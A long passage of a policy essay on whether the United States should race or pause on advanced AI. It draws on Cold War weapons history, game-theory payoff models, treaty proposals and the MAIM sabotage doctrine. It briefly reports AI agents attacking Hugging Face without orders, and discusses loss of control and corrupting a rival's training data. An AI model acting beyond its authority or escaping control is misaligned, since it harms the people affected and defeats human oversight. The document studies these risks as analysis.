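Strauss later claimed that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test before starting, it would not have had time to catch up. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if the United States had followed its scientists' advice and begun a crash programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets still tested a two-stage bomb in November 1955. With better computers than in 1950 and some experience of small fusion reactions, the Americans would have matched it between September 1955 and April 1956, at worst about five months after the Soviets. York thought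 such a delay would have been harmless, because turning a prototype into a large arsenal takes years and the United States could produce weapons faster. It would also have had its stock of atomic bombs, including a half-megaton design that it tested in 1952.

York thought the Soviets would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958, because they would have had no American test to show them that a better design existed and no fallout from it to analyse. Wellerstein and Geist argue from Soviet sources that the layered bomb of 1953 was not the dead end Americans took it for and probably helped its designers find the two-stage method, which is a reason to doubt York's later dates. But his main conclusion still holds, because his worst case already assumes that the Soviets succeed on the date they actually did.

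Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that a president who had abstained alone would have suffered severe political damage once the Soviets appeared to be ahead. He judged that Truman chose correctly from too few options. The United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests, which each side could have monitored from outside the other's territory, while continuing theoretical work. Nobody put this to Truman. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted, but he argued that the proposal had to come before the first test and that no one explored it. Secrecy contributed to the omission, since the few people who knew of the debate were mostly arguing for or against a crash programme.

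### The missile gap

In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Senator John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the resulting "missile gap". In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later accounts put the real number at about four.

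The forecast had started from what Soviet industry could produce, much as Compton had reasoned about Germany, and Soviet boasting made it believable. The United States was actually ahead, but as president Kennedy kept enlarging the American missile force after the estimate fell. Many historians think that Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead, which would mean that the response to a nonexistent gap helped to put the United States in danger.

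The large American lead in number of nuclear weapons did not bring safety either, and it fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Kissinger and Allison report that, by the time of the Cuban missile crisis, American intelligence expected Soviet retaliation to kill perhaps 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

### The test moratorium

State Department records show that an American government working group in 1958 could not agree on whether a halt to nuclear testing would help or hurt the United States militarily. Its members thought the effect on the weapons laboratories would depend on how long the halt lasted and whether the staff believed it was permanent. They expected the Soviets to improve somewhat through leaks and espionage.

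The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but it did not. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in 1960. Then on 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of dozens of tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. The Soviets must have prepared for months while their diplomats were still negotiating a permanent ban. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

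This episode supports the fear that a rival will use a joint pause to prepare a sprint, but it gives weaker support to the view that such a sprint would be disastrous. The other parties knew immediately that the moratorium was over, the United States kept its lead in missiles, and less than two years later all three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. That treaty has no inspections, yet Bundy wrote in 1982 that the world had lived with it for almost twenty years.

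### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The United States had been developing them since the Second World War and knew that the Soviets might have them too. Nixon's government considered them slow and unpredictable, believed that nuclear weapons would deter anyone from using them against Americans, and did not want to encourage poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, but did not provide for inspections.

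The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

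Both sides of the AI debate can cite Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Someone who distrusts agreements can point out that the Soviets cheated on a huge scale for nearly two decades, despite the American example and a signed treaty. A supporter of restraint can reply that the cheating never let the Soviets coerce or defeat the United States, and that the known victims of the Sverdlovsk leak were Soviet citizens. But the United States was safe largely because it had kept its nuclear weapons. Nixon gave up one means of retaliation while holding a better one, so his decision is weak evidence about a country that forgoes a technology for which it has no substitute.

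Of the five cases, it also comes closest to a counterexample to Kissinger's claim. A defender of the claim could answer that the United States had developed the weapons before giving them up, and that it never thought its survival depended on them. That answer saves the claim but reduces it to a much less informative one, that great powers build what they believe they cannot survive without. The dispute is over whether AI is such a technology.

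### What five cases can support

Officials overestimated the German bomb programme and the Soviet missile force. They underestimated how soon the Soviets would have an atomic bomb and how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was, but they were roughly right that the Soviets would pursue a hydrogen bomb. Threat inflation is therefore a recurring error, but it is not consistent enough to correct by discounting every alarming estimate. Physical evidence from captured documents, satellite photographs and a defector did more than argument to correct the mistakes.

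The cases also suggest that the strength of the argument depends on what a country would have left if it fell behind. In 1942 the United States had no way to counter an atomic bomb, so the case for building one was strong even though the threat turned out to be empty. In 1950 the threat was real, but the case for rushing was weaker because the country had a large stock of atomic bombs.

These cases don't show how often restraint succeeds or fails. Only two of them, the moratorium and the renunciation of biological weapons, involved restraint. If restraint led to disaster half the time, two independent attempts would still both avoid it a quarter of the time. These two were hardly independent, since they involved the same two rivals during the Cold War. The selection is also skewed, because historians study weapons that somebody built or nearly built, while an idea that every government quietly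 dropped leaves few records. So "never in history" partly reflects which technologies became famous.

### How AI differs

Governments invented and owned nuclear weapons, so Truman could decide American policy in a seven-minute meeting. As Allison points out, private companies now decide which AI models to train and what risks to take with them. They compete with each other as well as with China. A president who wanted speed could largely leave these companies alone, but forgoing advanced AI would require restraining them.

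The General Advisory Committee noted that the hydrogen bomb had no known use outside war, so forgoing it would not have held back medicine or industry. Advanced AI promises large benefits in both, which give a rival reasons to build it besides fear. American restraint in AI is therefore even less likely to persuade a rival by example than restraint on the hydrogen bomb was in 1950. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence will probably follow the path of other "non-kinetic" innovations, and that strategists should study how states managed or failed to control earlier information technologies.

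Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, and other countries could detect the explosion. Developers can train and test an AI model inside a data centre, with no single moment at which it becomes dangerous and no fallout for a rival to collect. Computer chips can be counted, but whether that would be enough to verify an agreement is a separate problem. York was relaxed about five months because it took time to get from a successful test to a usable arsenal. AI may not have that delay, since a developer can copy a finished model onto thousands of machines almost at once, although a factory or an army still needs time to make use of it.

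The last difference is that AI may act on its own. A hydrogen bomb in storage has no goals, and its owners worried mainly about accidents and unauthorised launches. They fitted electronic locks to prevent these, and Allison observes that once the United States had such locks, it had an interest in the Soviets having them too. Washington and Beijing have a similar interest in each other's ability to control AI. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so without an order from anyone, and a launch lock can't prevent that kind of action. The Joint Chiefs could assume that the United States would control its own bomb and could use it to offset a Soviet one. A government that rushes to match a rival's AI can assume the same only if its developers know how to keep the system under control.

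## When restraint pays in a race

Truman approved the hydrogen bomb because he expected a Soviet one, while the Soviets were building theirs to counter an American threat. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. In the standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) notes that a householder can bar the windows without threatening anyone but burglars, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain needed its navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast, trade or colonies. Similarly, an AI model that finds flaws in American software so that Americans can repair them can also find flaws in Chinese software.

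Leaders who overlook the security dilemma tend to treat a rival's objections as proof of bad intentions. In 1949 Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". British governments made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy. The security dilemma explains races between states that mainly want safety, but it is a poor guide to a state that wants conquest.

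### Two kinds of race

Whether restraint can last depends on what each state would do if it knew the other would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In an assurance game, each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. The classic example is Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who suspects another will leave has a reason to leave first.

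The usual case for racing treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes. People sometimes conclude that they must race because they have left out an option. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and it recommended building. The argument that America must race because China will race also leaves out the possibility that neither does.

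### A worked example

Suppose that two equally matched countries, A and B, must each choose between racing to superintelligence and halting. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the payoff is 10 for winning, -10 for losing, and 0 for a joint halt. A catastrophe, such as a loss of control, has a payoff of -100 for each country. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if one country races and 15% if both do, because they cut corners to beat each other.

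If A races alone, it has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 100, so on average it gets 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. B gets an average of 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 100 = −19. If both race, each is as likely to gain 10 as to lose 10, so those amounts cancel out. Each also has a 15% chance of losing 100, which makes the average 0.15 × (−100) = −15.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A 0, B 0 | A −19, B −1 |
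| **A races** | A −1, B −19 | A −15, B −15 |

A does better by halting if B halts (0 rather than −1) and by racing if B races (−15 rather than −19). The same is true for B, so this is an assurance game. A joint halt and a joint race are both stable, meaning neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

The joint halt is stable only if racing alone has a negative expected value. If winning is worth w, a catastrophe does harm c, and a lone racer causes one with probability p, that expected value is (1 − p)w − pc, which is negative when p exceeds w/(w + c). Here the threshold is 10/110, or about 9.1%, so a risk of 10% is just enough to make the halt stable.

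If a country's rival is already racing, abstaining still leaves it with the 10% risk of catastrophe, and it loses the race if no catastrophe occurs. Racing is therefore the better choice until the risk with both countries racing exceeds 19%, so the country should abstain only if its own entry would add more than nine percentage points to the risk.

Governments usually have to guess what a rival will do. Suppose first that A's choice has no effect on B's. Halting leaves A 4 points worse off than racing if B races, and only 1 point better off if B halts, so A should halt only if it is more than 80% sure that B will halt. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If B would certainly race if A did, racing would give A a certain −15, and halting would be better if the chance that B would then halt too was above 21%. This assumes that B can see A halt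 before deciding, which is not true of secret programmes.

According to Jervis, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the fear of showing restraint when a rival does not. Countries that can survive being cheated can wait and see. If the harm from losing were 5 instead of 10, A would need to be only 62% sure that B would show restraint, when neither influences the other. Better defences against a rival's AI would therefore make restraint easier. So would splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, as Jervis suggests, because neither side then loses much if the other cheats once.

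With other numbers, the race becomes a game of Chicken. If one racer creates a 5% risk and two create a 25% risk, racing alone is worth 4.5, abstaining alone −14.5 and a mutual race −25. Each country then wants to race only if its rival abstains. A government therefore gains by convincing its rival that it will never slow down, but the result is disastrous if both governments try this.

### When one leader is less worried

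Suppose A's leader thinks that one racer creates only a 2% risk and two racers a 3% risk. Racing alone now looks worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, so A races even if its leader is certain that B will halt. If B races, A still does better by racing, with an expected payoff of −3 rather than −11.8. If B's leader makes the same estimates, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

If B's leader still believes the original risks, the outcome is no better. B would prefer a joint halt, but since A will race anyway, B's best reply is to race too. So one confident leader is enough to start a race, however frightened the other is. Proving to A that B has halted would not help, because A's leader never doubted it.

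*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' views into three groups, which helps explain such disagreements. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first developer of superintelligence to overpower everyone else and keep control of the system, so for them winning is worth a great deal and p is low. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect equally rapid progress but think people will probably lose control. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power, so for them both the benefit of winning and the danger are smaller. A dominance believer and an extinction believer can both accept the worked example's reasoning and still disagree about whether to race.

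Leaders can also differ in how much risk they would knowingly accept. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that officials would tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. By the formula w/(w + c), a leader who would race only below Compton's limit must consider catastrophe more than 300,000 times as bad as winning is good.

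The problem gets worse as more parties become able to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have competed at the frontier, so a joint halt would have to include fewer than 72 developers.

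### How competition erodes safety

In the worked example, a country either races or halts. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead assumes that everybody races and examines how careful the racers will be. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

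A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper calculates how much safety each team would choose if every team responded as well as possible to the others. With e at 1 and μ at 2, its formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
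|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the paper's model, more information surprisingly makes the race more dangerous. If every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the nearest rival allows. It takes every precaution when the lead is large but few when it is small. If two teams know nothing about either team's capability, both choose complete safety, because cutting corners would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the danger.

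Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than the speed gained by cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk. For two teams with full information, halving enmity lowers it from 42% to 23%.

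The public estimates that put China about six months behind suggest the real race is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. They also support Anthropic's argument that a larger lead would leave more room for caution. But this does not mean governments should keep each other ignorant. Jervis thinks inspection helps states cooperate, because each can check that the other is holding back. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cannot agree to hold back, so learning about a rival can only affect how recklessly they race.

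In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants tended to choose unsafe development more often when they were losing, and their choices also depended on their opponent's earlier choices. Risk appetite alone did not explain the pattern. The result shows that competition can change how people treat a risk. But the participants were playing a simplified game and were not responsible for a country's survival, so it doesn't show how much competition would change a government's decisions.

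### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Racing to the Precipice* cannot represent a catastrophe that costs many times what success is worth. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that limit and let each of two states choose between racing and pausing. A pause makes development completely safe, while racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins. They base that figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Four variables determine which choice is better:

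- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, uses the value of a safe win as its unit. C = 5 means that catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result of the race less predictable.

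These values determine which of four strategic "worlds" the two states are in. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, as in the worked example. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Under the paper's formulas, a joint pause between two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 is stable if C is above about 1.6. Pausing while the rival races is the better choice only if C is above about 8.9. The payoffs in the worked example, put on the same scale, make C equal to 4.5, which is between these two thresholds. Both models therefore imply that a country should halt if its rival halts and race if its rival races.

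If σ doubles, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one state always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides which one, though they interpret it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

If the frontrunner would win 88% of the time when both states made the same choice, it would pause even against a racing laggard once C reached about 1.4. In the same case, the laggard would race against a paused frontrunner unless C was above about 3.6. A large American lead might therefore make Washington more willing to pause and Beijing less willing, which complicates the case for building a lead before negotiating.

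In this model, two states that observe a "moratorium" still compete, and one of them eventually wins safely, so pausing does not reduce the prize. The result therefore supports delaying superintelligence for safety much better than it supports forgoing it for good. The model also leaves out pacing, although the paper suggests adding a third option in which states continue development with more attention to safety.

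Whether leaders pause depends on how much harm they expect from AI. Roussel and colleagues think this concern is growing. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, and to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that November. They also cite President Joe Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results, the creation of government AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity.

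This is weak evidence about the people who would make the decision. Most of it comes from the United States and Britain, none of it measures what Chinese leaders believe, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These are reasons to be careful with the claim that a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume, though they don't affect the mathematics.

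### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that if both are true, a race threatens the racer's own security in three ways.

China would have good reason to attack if an American system could disable its nuclear deterrent, since it might prefer a limited strike on American data centres to permanent subjection. The United States could try to avoid this by keeping China in the race, but then it might not win. It would also lose its lead if China could steal its research, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to use force.

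Loss of control also becomes more likely, because a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. Gradual progress would give other countries time to catch up or interfere. After a sudden jump, developers would have little time to discover whether their methods of control still worked. If they lost control, a system strong enough to defeat every army could destroy the country that built it.

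Even a controlled system could destroy American democracy, because the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over China. This undermines the argument that America must win to protect democracy. The risk would do less to deter a Chinese leader, who might welcome more power at home, though he would have to worry about who operated the system.

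Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that if there is even a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political collapse, the United States and China would both prefer that neither build superintelligence. That follows only if the combined danger is large compared with the prize, and they do not estimate either. In the worked example, a leader who believed there was a 2% chance of catastrophe, which is hardly negligible, would still race.

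They also claim that imperfect verification would be enough, because a state that strongly prefers a joint halt can accept some doubt about its rival. They are right that a stronger preference allows more doubt, but the amount varies a great deal. In the worked example, the state needs 80% confidence. If one racer instead created a 15% risk and two racers created a 20% risk, 35% confidence would be enough.

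Finally, Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who think superintelligence would be decisive. Someone can accept all of it and still want a modest lead for cyber operations or diplomacy, and they agree that America can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. They also don't recommend that America stop alone. A shorter version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), urges Trump to oppose any attempt to develop superintelligence "at home and abroad".

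### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that voluntary restraint would work, because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and without verification each side would continue in secret. They also reject an American crash programme, since China would respond before it succeeded. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that seems close to giving its owner dominance or escaping its owner's control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

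A state could start with spying and then secretly corrupt a rival's training data or have an insider tamper with a model. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

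To keep the standoff stable, they propose that governments make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, put data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Inspections would help distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades but think it would give states a reason to accept more transparency.

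The threat of sabotage could restrain a leader who thinks the danger of AI is small, which reassurance cannot do. In the worked example, a leader who believes the risk is 2% values racing alone at 7.8. If sabotage would leave that leader's country as badly off as losing the race, at −10, racing is no longer worthwhile once the rival's sabotage is more than about 44% likely to succeed. This deterrence can work even if the two governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, as long as they believe each other's threats.

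The main objection to threatening to attack a rival's AI projects is that governments may not know when to carry out the threat, because a better training method is a much less clear signal than a nuclear missile launch. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China cannot reliably monitor each other's AI development. A government might miss an important advance until its rival is already dominant, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack needlessly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* makes the related point that plans to stop AI projects by force assume there is a stage of progress that outsiders can detect and at which stopping a project would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

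Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, which makes covert sabotage hard to notice. This helps the saboteur delay a project without starting a war, but a government that doesn't know it has been attacked doesn't learn what it risks by continuing. An attack, or the ability to carry one out, has to be visible to deter a rival, and visible attacks invite retaliation.

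In reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. This is a fair answer to the charge that the proposal creates a new danger, but it doesn't show that the stabilising measures would work. Katzke and Futerman also expect a rival to attack rather than accept defeat, but they treat this as a reason to fear war. Whether the threat restrains a race or turns it into a conflict depends largely on whether each side can tell what the other is building.

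### Abstaining alone and halting together

The models give considerable support to the claim that a country takes a security risk by abstaining while its rival races, because it gives up the prize and remains exposed to the catastrophe. But a government that believed its own entry would raise the risk of catastrophe enough, by more than nine percentage points in the worked example, should stay out even if it expected to lose.

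The claim that not developing advanced AI is a security risk is much weaker against a joint halt. A joint halt could still fail because someone cheats, and in the models it could also fail because a leader who thinks the danger is small enough would race regardless. Trump's remarks in September 2026 suggest that he may be such a leader. American officials who say a joint halt is impossible because someone would refuse it may be attributing their own government's choice to China.

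## Whether a slowdown would hold

Governments that agreed to slow AI down would still have to make the slowdown last, and opponents argue that trying to do so creates new dangers. Delayed progress could arrive all at once, or the work could move to less careful developers. Safety researchers might lose the models they need to study. Secret projects might overtake open ones, and an authority strong enough to stop the secret projects could itself become a threat.

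### Stored-up progress

AI models improve because developers use more chips and find better training methods. A ban on large training runs doesn't by itself stop anyone from buying chips or finding better methods, so when the ban ends, developers could use all the chips and methods they accumulated during it. Researchers call this unused stock an overhang.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that tries to avoid a sudden jump in AI ability when a pause ends. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose that this continues and, purely for illustration, that developers' stock of chips doubles every year. Over three years, better methods would multiply developers' effective computing power by 27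 and extra chips would multiply it by 8, for a combined factor of 216. Without a ban, developers would use that gain gradually, over a series of models. If they trained no large models for three years but kept buying chips and improving methods, their next large model could use the whole gain at once. Stopping research as well would cut the jump to a factor of 8, and also freezing the stock of chips would remove it.

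The jump after a ban would take developers no further than they would have gone without one, but they would skip the intermediate models, which might have revealed problems while they were still small. An overhang is therefore a good argument against a ban that covers only training and ends suddenly. It is a weaker argument against pacing, because developers who keep training models use new chips and methods as they arrive instead of letting them accumulate.

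A narrow halt may also achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. The estimate comes from a forecasting model, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

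### Work that moves elsewhere

If one company slows down, its competitors may not. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four frontier models in roughly the six weeks before Anthropic announced its delay. Google would presumably have released them anyway, and nothing suggests that Google was less careful. But American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that stops alone mostly changes which company leads.

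AI development can also move abroad. Leahy and Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI oppose a ban on new American data centres partly for this reason. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they expect companies to build in places such as the United Arab Emirates instead, or to spend the money on better methods. As evidence of what better methods can achieve, they report that training a model equal to OpenAI's early GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73. The drop in cost shows that a data-centre ban would not stop progress. A ban could still slow it, because companies already spend heavily on both chips and methods, and losing either would set them back.

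Policymakers in Washington worry most that a slowdown would shift AI development to China. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next competitor arrived. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about the United States slowing down alone, because Chinese developers would then have fewer American models to copy, less cheap second-hand training data and fewer published ideas to follow. It also adds two months to the usual seven-month estimate of the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. It concludes that limits on American computing power would eliminate a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

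Much depends on whether China can keep copying American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If such defences hold, China will progress more slowly and the American lead will grow. But China would then no longer slow down when the United States did, so the larger lead would shrink faster during an American slowdown.

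*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI computing power at nine to one, lower than the sixteen to one that ChinaTalk takes from the Institute for Progress. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead, match China's research speed with part of its chips, and use the rest for safety and for deploying AI. He adds that careful development may not slow progress at all, since accidents have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. The argument is persuasive as long as export controls hold and American developers can speed up again when they need to. It is much weaker if a short lead in models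 is enough to do serious damage, as it might be in cyber operations.

### Models to study

Safety researchers learn by testing models, so a pause could leave them without the models they most need to study. Amodei used a version of this argument against the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the argument now supports slowing down, because current models are good enough to learn a great deal from and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

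Researchers would keep every existing model during a pause, so the objection that it would hinder safety research applies only to problems that appear in models stronger than today's. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to be of that kind, but they think people might not survive building such models to study them. They also reject the hope that AI will soon do the safety research itself, because they doubt anyone could be confident that an AI was either trustworthy or safe to use while untrustworthy. That seems a fair reason not to rely on AI for this research. But it leaves human researchers to solve the problem using weaker systems, and nobody knows whether what they learn would apply to stronger ones.

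Pauses have already interrupted safety work. In August 2026 Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and a pause at OpenAI the next month covered evaluation as well as training. However, a rule can exempt safety work. Anthropic now keeps each new frontier model out of research on its successors for 14 days, but lets safety researchers use it immediately.

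### A treaty that stops early

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a halt that might last decades. Their proposed treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the treaty would prohibit training a similar model by the same methods. People could still use existing models.

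To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and put them in monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Together, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, such a cluster would need about two years to reach the upper limit and a week to reach the lower one. A secret project would therefore have to hide many more chips, along with their electricity supply.

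If methods kept improving threefold a year, though, a model that would take the same small cluster two years to train at the start would take it under three months two years later. The treaty therefore also restricts research on making general AI more capable. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and rely on intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That number is not very reassuring, because the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands and hid its true size for years, and restricting research looks much less reliable than counting chips.

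Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds a dangerous system, because afterwards inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Waiting would also let chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities, which Scher and colleagues think probably don't exist yet on a large scale. They set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability. But an early halt gives up more benefits and requires governments to act on weaker evidence.

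The treaty would preserve existing chips, so a country that withdrew could develop advanced AI quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay that country by a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, and they admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

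The treaty would also give power to whoever runs it. Its executive council would start with two members, the United States and China, and governments would have new reasons to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. That answers people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is distant or impossible would see the treaty as accepting a certain loss of freedom to prevent a speculative one.

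### The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known precedent for such a treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, forbids other members to acquire them, and provides for inspections of civilian nuclear facilities. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty.

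Some members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty broke it. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed. The treaty was also only partly responsible for the restraint of countries that didn't build weapons, because American promises of protection gave several allies less reason to build them.

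This record shows that a treaty can slow the spread of a dangerous technology for decades despite cheating. Whether that would be enough for AI depends on how much harm a single failure would do. The world has survived each new nuclear state, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, it might not survive the first superintelligent system. Their treaty would also require more of the leading powers, which would have to stop their own development as well as everyone else's.

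### A ban that waits for others

Leahy and Alfour also want a global prohibition on superintelligence, but they distinguish it from what they call its precursors, such as data centres and current models. Precursors help armies, scientists and businesses, so Leahy and Alfour consider it unilateral disarmament for one country to ban them alone. The agreements they propose would take effect only once enough countries had joined, so no country would have to go first and trust others to follow. The fear that others won't follow is what makes restraint hard in an assurance game.

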